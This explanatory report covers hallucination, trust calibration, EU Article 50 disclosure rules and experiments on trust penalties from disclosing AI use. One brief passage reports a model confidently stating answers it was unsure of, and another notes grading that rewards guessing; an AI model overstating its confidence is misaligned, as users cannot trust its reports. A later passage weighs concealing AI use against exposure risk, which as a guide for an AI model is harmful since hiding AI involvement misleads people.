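# Hallucination detection and AI disclosure as trust measures in generative AI products

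## What trust signals are and how calibrated trust is measured

A trust signal in a generative AI product is anything the product shows people to help them judge how far to believe its output. Products such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and then write new text in reply to a request. The writing is fluent whether or not the content is right, so the wording alone gives readers little help in judging accuracy. Makers of these products use two kinds of signal. AI disclosure is a notice or label telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that AI helped to make some content. Hallucination detection estimates whether an answer, or a statement inside it, is likely to be false or unsupported, and the product shows the result as a score, highlight or flag.

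### Hallucination and groundedness

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false, or that its source material does not support. These faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a chatbot might answer employees' questions from a company handbook that gives 20 days of leave. If the chatbot answers 25, the handbook does not support the claim, even if the company raised the allowance to 25 last week. If it answers 20 and the handbook is out of date, the answer is supported but false. Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied source documents support every claim in an answer, and it does not protect against errors in the documents themselves.

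*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a related pair of terms from the research literature. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, while an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In ten separate trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word in the prompt has only one.

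Many products try to prevent unsupported claims with retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant documents and has the model answer from them. This reduces the problem, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models still frequently contradicted the documents they were given or added information the documents didn't support.

### Why models still hallucinate

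Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the distribution of language in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Any language model can double as a classifier for that question, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Try the classifier on an even mix of true statements and randomly chosen plausible errors, and its misclassification rate puts a floor under the rate at which the model itself writes errors:

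error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The term δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. (The paper calls this property calibration, meaning calibration of the model's probabilities, not of anyone's trust.) For birthdays the middle term is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A name doesn't predict a birthday, so the classifier can only guess for people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, and the floor is high.

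For arbitrary facts like these, the result implies that a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It is unlikely to get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites earlier studies which found that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It adds that medicine and law are full of rare terms, and that people ask models about those fields because they lack the expertise to check the answers.

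A second stage, post-training, refines the model, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive this stage because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.9 it loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. They also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of limited use.

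Current models show the tradeoff between guessing and declining to answer. In its September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor. It therefore gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a score of 67, which implies that about 12% are wrong. This is a large advance since the benchmark appeared, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The company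 has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", a name that can mislead, since it measures the share of wrong answers among only the responses that were not correct. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it declines most of the others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so nearly all of its responses that are not correct are refusals or partial answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8%. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than any other model, but its published scores imply a rate somewhat above half.

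The measured error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 generation, 12.7% of the older o3 model's claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI measured this on prompts chosen for their difficulty and warns that the rates do not show how common errors are in ordinary use.

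### Notices and flags

A user of a good model in 2026 gets mostly right answers, mixed with some wrong ones that look the same. An AI disclosure is identical on every answer, and so is a general warning, such as a line under the chat box noting that the AI can make mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong and all ten carry the notice, an answer with the notice still has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The notice can inform someone who took the chatbot for a person or thought it never erred, and European Union law requires disclosure partly so that people can calibrate their trust. It may also prompt people to check answers, but they would have to rely on that checking, not the notice, to tell right answers from wrong ones.

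A hallucination detector scores or flags an answer, or parts of it, as likely false or unsupported. Its output varies with the answer. If the detector is any good, errors are more common among the answers it flags than among the rest, so even a user who knows nothing about the subject can act on its flags.

A model's tone is a poor substitute for trust signals. When testing Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

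### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for how people respond to trust signals come from research on older machines. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, covers autopilots, ship navigation, factory control and many other systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting an answer without checking it. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do.

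Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't fully determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. A student may doubt a chatbot's answer but hand it in anyway because the essay is due in ten minutes. A notice that lowers trust scores on a questionnaire may therefore not change behaviour.

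People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and eventually ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. With generative AI, overreliance means accepting wrong answers and underreliance means rejecting right ones.

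Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, apply this framework to language models but prefer "undertrust" to "distrust", because too little trust leads to missed opportunities.

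Lee and See add two further properties because matching trust to capability on average is not enough. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) and follows the system's changes from moment to moment (temporal specificity). A user who has 90% confidence in every answer from a 90%-accurate chatbot has the right overall level of trust, but that trust doesn't help them decide which answers to reject. For trust signals, calibrated trust means trust that rises and falls with the actual reliability of the system or the particular answer.

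A fall in average trust is not evidence of calibration. The fall might correct earlier overtrust, or it might leave people trusting a reliable system too little. An average also cannot show whether people became more doubtful of the wrong answers in particular or of all answers equally. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the share of answers a person judges correct that are actually wrong, and notes that someone who judges every answer wrong will have the lowest false trust. That person would not be well calibrated. A better measure is discrimination, which is how much more often a person accepts right answers than wrong ones.

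### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user accepts or rejects each one. A good decision is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Discrimination is the percentage of right answers accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers accepted.

| Signal | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Total accepted | Good decisions | Discrimination |
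|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 8 | 93 | 87 | 14 points |
| General warning | 75 | 7 | 82 | 78 | 13 points |
| Specific flag | 84 | 3 | 87 | 91 | 63 points |

The warning lowers acceptance most, so it would seem more effective than the flag if judged by total acceptance alone, but it leads to the worst decisions. With the warning, the user rejects eleven more answers, ten of which are right, and false trust barely changes, from 8.6% to 8.5%. The flag lowers acceptance by about half as much, but most of the additional answers rejected are wrong, so false trust drops to 3.4%.

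Counting good decisions has its own weakness, because it treats both mistakes as equally bad. A user who accepted all 100 answers unread would make 90 good decisions, more than the user who tried to judge them with no signal, but would have a discrimination of zero. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong answer is c times as bad as rejecting a right one. The weighted total of mistakes, where lower is better, is then 8c + 5 with no signal, 7c + 15 with the warning and 3c + 6 with the flag. With these numbers, the warning beats no signal only when c is above 10, which could well hold for a drug dose but probably doesn't for a film recommendation. The flag beats both when c is above 0.2.

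### Measuring the detector

Whether a flag can do this for a user depends on the detector behind it. Suppose the detector in the example flags 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones.

- Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, in this case 80%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are errors: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags by mistake, in this case 10%.
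- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random sound item; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

More than half of this detector's flags are false, but the user in the example still does well by rechecking the 17 flagged answers and keeping three of the nine correct ones. However, precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the chatbot improved until only 2 answers in 100 were wrong, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 14%, meaning roughly six in every seven flags would be false. A user might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

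AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one error with one sound item, however rare errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce flags that are mostly wrong. AUROC also describes the detector's ranking across all thresholds, whereas a product that shows flags has to pick one. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

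## The European Union's rule that people be told they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required AI disclosure since 2 August 2026. It applies to providers, the companies or public bodies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. Providers must design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes exceptions for cases where this is obvious and for some police work.

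The *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) contain the European Commission's advice on applying the rule. The Commission is the EU's executive. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, left formal adoption until the translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's website offered the guidelines in 23 languages and described them as adopted.

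### What the notice is for

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (20 July 2026) says the notice should help people make informed decisions about the system's outputs, avoid overreliance, and "calibrate their trust" in the content and the interaction. The Commission attributes all three purposes to Recital 132, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act.

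*Recital 132*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives only the risks of "impersonation or deception" as the reason for the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The claim that this notice calibrates people's trust is therefore the Commission's own. The notice directly prevents one kind of deception, but calibrating trust also depends on how reliable the AI is.

### Which systems the rule covers

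Suppose an invented bank has a chat window on its website, where "Emma", shown with a photo of a smiling woman, answers customers' questions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the rule covers Emma only if she meets four conditions:

1. Emma is an AI system. An out-of-office email or a set of canned replies that follows fixed rules is not.
2. Emma's purpose includes interaction, a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what a person writes, says or does. One question and one reply are enough, and the AI may speak first. A face-recognition gate only collects data, so it doesn't qualify.
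3. The interaction is direct. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. The bank can't avoid the rule merely by giving staff the power to step in.
4. The interaction is with human beings ("natural persons" in legal language). Messages between machines don't count if they never reach a person.

These conditions cover customer service chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions, social media bots and coding agents. They exclude spam filters, recommender systems, automatic translation and text completion, even though some of these also make errors that people may accept.

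If the bank buys Emma from a software company and uses it unchanged, the software company must comply with the rule. If the bank builds its own system, or retrains someone else's and launches it under its own name, the bank becomes the provider and must comply itself. Companies outside the EU must comply if they sell there, and releasing a system as open source doesn't remove the duty. Systems that exist only for scientific research are exempt, so researchers can still test whether people can distinguish an AI voice from a human one without disclosing which is which.

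### When the AI is obvious

A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are talking to an AI, a standard from EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market. It then considers whether an average member of that audience would recognise the AI in the circumstances of use.

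The European Commission wants this exception kept narrow, for cases where "almost no doubt" is left, so Emma would need a notice. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, and a human profile picture or a natural voice makes the AI less obvious. The provider can't use the exception if the general public can use the system and its audience includes children, elderly people or others who may find it harder to recognise an AI.

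The Commission's examples of obvious AI include code assistants that only professional developers can use, internal assistants for trained staff, and tools that help trained health professionals with diagnosis. Characters in a single-player video game can also qualify. The Commission does not count lifelike robotic pets or helpdesk chatbots whose replies customers might mistake for a person's.

A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent. It does not cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes, so the disclosure rule still applies when a victim reports a burglary to a police chatbot.

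### What counts as notice

Article 50 requires the notice to be clear, easy to distinguish from its surroundings, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than the first interaction. It doesn't prescribe particular wording or a format. The European Commission gives examples of adequate and inadequate notices.

| Suitable forms of notice | Not enough alone |
|---|---|
| A banner or opening message such as "You are interacting with an AI system" | A sentence in the terms and conditions |
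| A spoken statement at the start of a call | A distinctive tone at the start of a call |
| An AI label at the top of an email that an agent sends | A watermark or metadata that the reader can't see |
| A text notice together with a lasting "AI" symbol | The word "assistant" |
| A plain notice beside the box where the user types | "Services on this website use AI" or "this system uses LLMs" |

The unsuitable forms fail for different reasons. People rarely read terms and conditions. The word "assistant" can also describe a human. A customer can't tell from the statement about the website whether Emma is one of the services that use AI. Many customers won't recognise the term "LLM" (large language model).

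In most cases, one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings: when users are vulnerable, conversations are long and emotional, people may become attached to an AI companion, or the subject is health, law, insurance or money. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

More notices can make each one less effective. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear constantly, and asks providers to fit their notices to the context and audience. It sets no interval for reminders, so providers have to judge how many a worried customer will read before she starts ignoring them. Repeating the notice reminds her that Emma is an AI but doesn't help her judge whether its latest answer on insurance is right.

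### AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose not only that it is an AI but also on whose behalf it is acting. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, it should tell the person who answers that it is an AI working for a particular customer. A provider often can't predict whom its agent will contact, so it must design and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a human.

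Agents should also identify themselves to the person who gave them the task, at each new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when the agent relies on another AI's output. A notice at that point is more informative than a standing one because it can draw the user's attention to the part of a task that no human has supplied or checked, though it doesn't show whether the other AI was right.

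### Marks and labels on content

Other parts of Article 50 cover AI-generated content, which can be shared outside the system that made it. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata, and to make a means of detection available. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other providers' systems as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover source code, very short outputs or AI help with standard editing.

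An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That extension, which has now ended, did not cover the notice in Article 50(1), so an older chatbot that also wrote text had to identify itself as an AI from August.

An invisible mark helps only if someone checks for it, and a reader who suspects nothing probably never will. The Commission treats "first exposure" as the moment when a person decides to verify the content and opens a detection tool.

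Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. Art and satire may carry a less intrusive disclosure. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons is not a deployer and needn't label it, even on social media, but the provider of the tool must still mark the file.

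Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They can omit the label if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must address the text's substance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI-written newspaper summary needs no label if the editor-in-chief has exercised editorial control over it, but an article that another AI reviewed and a human checked only for grammar still needs one.

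Because of the exemption, this label may indicate something about accuracy, which the chatbot notice does not. If publishers follow the rule, labelled text lacks substantive human review, someone answerable for it, or both, which is a reason to read it more carefully. But the inference is weak. Reviewers miss errors, cautious publishers may label reviewed text anyway, and an unlabelled article may have been written by a human who checked nothing. Readers would also have to know about the exemption, which the words "generated by AI" don't explain.

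### The Code of Practice and the fines

Companies can show that they comply with the rules on AI-generated content by following a voluntary code. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers, who may use a set of EU icons. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have judged the code adequate.

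About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, had 266, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories to the section on marking. The code doesn't cover Article 50(1), so signing it is no evidence that a chatbot's notice is good enough. Providers choose their own measures to comply with Article 50(1), taking the guidelines into account.

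Breaking any of these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum fine is therefore €30 million for a large company with a turnover of €1 billion, and €300,000 for a small one with a turnover of €10 million. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT.

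### California and China

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, is narrower than the EU rule and covers only companion chatbots, which offer social relationships. Operators must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was. For users the operator knows are minors, the law also sets an interval for reminders, which the EU guidelines do not. By default, the chatbot must remind these users at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

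China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are closer to the EU's rules on content. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated material and hidden labels in the metadata of files. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be. The EU encourages, but does not require, platforms that merely pass on other people's content to preserve its labels. China's labels vary with the evidence, as a hallucination detector's flags do, but the evidence concerns who or what made the content, not whether it is accurate.

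### From a notice to calibrated trust

Suppose a customer asks Emma, a chatbot, whether her travel insurance covers a cancelled skiing holiday. The notice that Emma is an AI can calibrate the customer's trust only if she sees it and didn't already know. She also needs a roughly correct idea of how reliable chatbots are on such questions, which she must get from somewhere other than the notice, and she has to adjust her trust to match.

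If that idea is wrong, the notice can make her trust less accurate. Suppose she believes bank staff answer 95% of insurance questions correctly and chatbots 70%. Learning that Emma is an AI lowers her confidence in the answers from 95% to 70%. If Emma is right 75% of the time, the error in her confidence shrinks from 20 points to 5. If Emma is right 97% of the time, it grows from 2 points to 27. People's ideas about AI also go out of date quickly because the models improve fast.

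Even if a customer correctly estimates how reliable Emma is on average, she can't tell from that which answers to reject. But if she knows that language models tend to get rare facts wrong and common ones right, she can apply that knowledge once the notice tells her she is talking to an AI. She might then check an obscure policy exclusion but not the bank's opening hours. The notice could therefore help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they already know where these systems fail.

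The exception for obvious AI also fits badly with the aim of calibrated trust. A trained doctor using a diagnostic tool knows that it is an AI, so it makes sense to omit a notice meant to prevent deception. But the doctor can still accept a wrong diagnosis. If the rule's main purpose were to prevent overreliance, knowing that the tool is an AI would not be enough reason to omit a warning, and the warning would have to be about the tool's errors.

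The strongest defence of the notice is that it corrects false beliefs about who is answering, whether or not it improves calibration. A customer who takes Emma for an employee may believe that a person has read her complaint, sympathises with her and will take responsibility for any promise. Those beliefs are false even if every answer is accurate. The notice does less against fraud, since a criminal can build a chatbot that ignores the law.

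The European Commission also appeals to personal autonomy and human dignity. Some people would rather discuss a debt or an illness with a human than with a machine, and they can't act on that preference if they don't know which they are talking to. This argument holds even when the AI would give better advice, because a customer who leaves Emma for a less accurate employee may get a worse answer but has made her own choice.

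The remaining defence of the notice is that it prompts people to check what they are told. This could help with accuracy, because a customer who looks up her policy can find out whether Emma was right. But she has to notice the message, remember it when the answer arrives and think the check worth her time. If she checks everything, she loses much of the convenience of asking a chatbot. She may instead just become warier and reject right answers along with wrong ones. Researchers have studied how people respond to basic AI notices in chatbots and to labels on work and news.

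## What happens to trust when AI use is disclosed in work and in news

Disclosing AI use often lowers trust in whoever used it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this effect with more than 5,000 participants. The disclosures came from people and companies that could have done the work without AI, whereas a chatbot's notice is about the chatbot itself. Other researchers have tested labels on news articles, health messages and social media posts, where the main question is whether readers believe the content.

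### People who disclose their AI use

In each experiment, participants judged someone who disclosed using AI for a task or someone who didn't. Ober (2025) gives three of the results in the university's report on the work, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

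In *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann say that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use appeared for routine emails, job application letters, tax refund estimates and advertising. It appeared among legal analysts and hiring managers as well as students and the general public.

The grading experiment also included a professor who used a human teaching assistant. Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, notes that students trusted the professor who used AI less than the one who used an assistant or the one who said nothing. So handing the grading to someone else does not alone explain the lower trust.

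Schilke and Reimann tested softer disclosures, some saying that AI had only proofread the work and others that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. The journal's editors add in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* (OBHDP, 2025) that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not the audience already knew about the AI.

Algorithm aversion, a general distrust of algorithms, doesn't fully explain the penalty either. In a passage Glessmer quotes, Schilke and Reimann write that people trusted a human who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. If participants had worried only about the AI's errors, they should have trusted the human more, since a human might catch some of those errors.

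The trust penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and people who thought AI was accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use made no difference, so some participants presumably trusted others less for something they did themselves.

Understanding AI may affect people's reactions to disclosure differently from using it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports an experiment in which 261 readers judged a fictitious author across six kinds of writing. When readers learned that AI had written the text, they rated the person as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, especially for emotional and personal writing. Readers with higher AI literacy were more tolerant, and even appreciative, of AI authorship.

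### Why the penalty arises

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's actions are proper in a given setting. People expect professors to grade and designers to design. Someone who admits to using AI seems to depart from that expectation, which makes observers less sure what else the person might do. Glessmer explains that breaking the rules lowers trust much more than following them raises it. That would explain why credit for honesty doesn't make up for the trust lost by using AI.

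In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann divide legitimacy into three judgements:

- Typicality is whether this is a normal way to do the job.
- Commitment is whether the person is making an effort and taking responsibility.
- Authenticity is whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgement.

One proposal is that observers first get a quick sense that using AI is unusual, that this prompts slower doubts about commitment and authenticity, and that those doubts lower trust.

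To see whether people have these concerns, the researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who says she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns. Some wrote that this wasn't common practice. Others thought she was "taking the easy route", or that a person's career shouldn't depend on a machine that can't see who they really are.

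These answers are weak evidence that the three concerns come up unprompted, because the survey defined each kind of legitimacy in words close to the expected answer. For example, it described one kind as being "seen as common practice", and the researchers looked for comments about typicality. The 54 people without concerns had no chance to explain why.

In the second study, an experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their co-workers. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 63% chance that the one who saw no disclosure trusted the director more, where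 50% would mean no effect. With so few participants, the true figure could be much smaller or larger, though a replication showed the same pattern.

The data fit the proposed chain of judgements but don't establish it. Schilke and Reimann varied the disclosure at random, so they can conclude that it caused the fall in trust. But they measured the three judgements rather than varying them, and people who had already lost trust in the director might have rated him as less committed for that reason. A dismissal letter is also the sort of personal message in which one would expect people to dislike AI use.

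### Whether the lower trust is deserved

Participants were reacting to the disclosure and not to worse work, but the penalty isn't necessarily a bias, because trust is partly about what someone will do next. One question in the warehouse study asked whether participants would give the director a task that was critical to them, even if they couldn't monitor him. A director who uses ChatGPT to save effort on a dismissal letter might save effort elsewhere too, and if so, it is reasonable to trust him less.

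Glessmer raises a similar objection. Schilke and Reimann recommend building workplaces where everyone accepts AI use, so that disclosing it damages trust less. Glessmer asks whether we should want such workplaces, and whether using AI is really valid. If students are paying for a professor's judgement, their disappointment doesn't come from a misunderstanding, so better communication wouldn't fix it.

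I find that defence hard to extend to all of the results, a reader might say, and with some reason.

Doubts about quality can't easily explain why people trusted a human using AI less than they trusted AI alone, unless they thought the human made the work worse. Such doubts also don't easily explain the penalty for using AI only to proofread, although participants may not have believed that proofreading was all the AI had done. But people who thought AI was accurate imposed a smaller penalty, so beliefs about quality must account for some of it. To settle the question, researchers would need to include AI users whose work really was better and others whose work was worse, and see whether trust varied with quality.

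### Labels on news articles

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a study of 3,861 British adults. The sample was unusually good because it came from a panel that was recruited by randomly selecting postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article, designed to look like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a one-sentence note that ChatGPT had generated it.

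The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about basic income, the policy it covered, fell by about 3% of its range. Support for the policy and concern about misinformation online didn't measurably change.

About half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. The estimates imply that the label carried a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. Much of the effect may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI, which about half the people asked had heard little or nothing about at the time.

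The experiment did not include a false article. If the label would have lowered readers' ratings of a false article by the same 0.16 points, it made them more doubtful of every labeled article without helping them tell true articles from false ones.

Earlier studies disagree about whether labels have any effect. Wang and colleagues cite several that found lower ratings of accuracy or quality and two that found no significant difference. They suspect that reliance on volunteer samples explains some of the disagreement. Results also depend on the outcome measured. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, cites a 2024 study by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted labelled news less but didn't rate it as less accurate or less fair.

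### How much a notice should say

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long notices on news articles that AI had helped to write. The short notices were a single line stating, for instance, that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The long ones described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

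The study was small, with 34 people in the final analysis. Each read four articles without a notice, then eight with either short or long notices. After each article they could spend a token to see the headline and publisher of the story the article was based on, and after every four they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Notice | Trust in political articles (out of 15) | Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | Source checks per article | Would subscribe |
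|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 9.9 | 0.31 | 50% |
| One line | 10.7 | 10.2 | 0.42 | 44% |
| Detailed | 10.7 | 9.2 | 0.46 | 28% |

The one-line notice did not measurably lower trust, which is one of the more encouraging results for disclosure. The detailed notice lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. Subscriptions were also lower with the detailed notice, although the overall difference from no notice fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Mentioning human review didn't prevent the loss of trust, as Schilke and Reimann had also found. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed notice, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to expand it for more detail.

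The increase in source checking looks promising, because readers who check can catch errors. But participants cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking, and a headline and a logo don't reveal much about an article's accuracy. The session without notices always came first, so practice or boredom could explain some of the change.

Prajod and colleagues excluded six other participants who missed or didn't read the notice in at least one session, even though the instructions told them to read it. Outside a laboratory, without such instructions, more people would presumably miss it, and any effect of the notice would be smaller.

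### Disclosure up front or later discovery

Long and colleagues tested what happens when an organisation discloses its AI use and when it is caught hiding it. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a statement that no AI was involved, and some saw neither. A final group saw the posts without a notice and was then told that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

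Disclosing AI use up front lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but trust in the CDC fell by only 0.01. When people discovered the AI use from a story instead, trust in the CDC fell by 0.51 points. Saying "edited" instead of "generated" didn't help. The story also accused the CDC of deliberately concealing its AI use, so the larger loss is probably as much a reaction to that accusation as to the AI use itself.

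Schilke and Reimann likewise found that exposure damaged trust more than disclosure did. Ober quotes Schilke as saying that trust suffers most when a third party reveals the AI use, for example after running an AI detector.

Someone who cares only about their reputation may do better by not disclosing AI use. Disclosure is certain to lose some trust, while staying silent loses trust only if someone finds out. Silence therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of exposure is below the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure. For trust in the CDC, that threshold is 0.01 divided by 0.51, or about 2%, so disclosure would nearly always be better (the 0.01 is an imprecise estimate, and this ignores the damage to the posts). If a graphic designer would lose 20% of clients' trust by disclosing and 40% by being exposed, silence is better as long as the chance of exposure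 is below one half.

This creates a problem for any disclosure rule, because honest people face a penalty that dishonest people may escape. Schilke and Reimann suggest enforcing mandatory policies with AI detectors, which Glessmer considers questionable. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a creator of finance posts who didn't disclose using AI to extend images, partly for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

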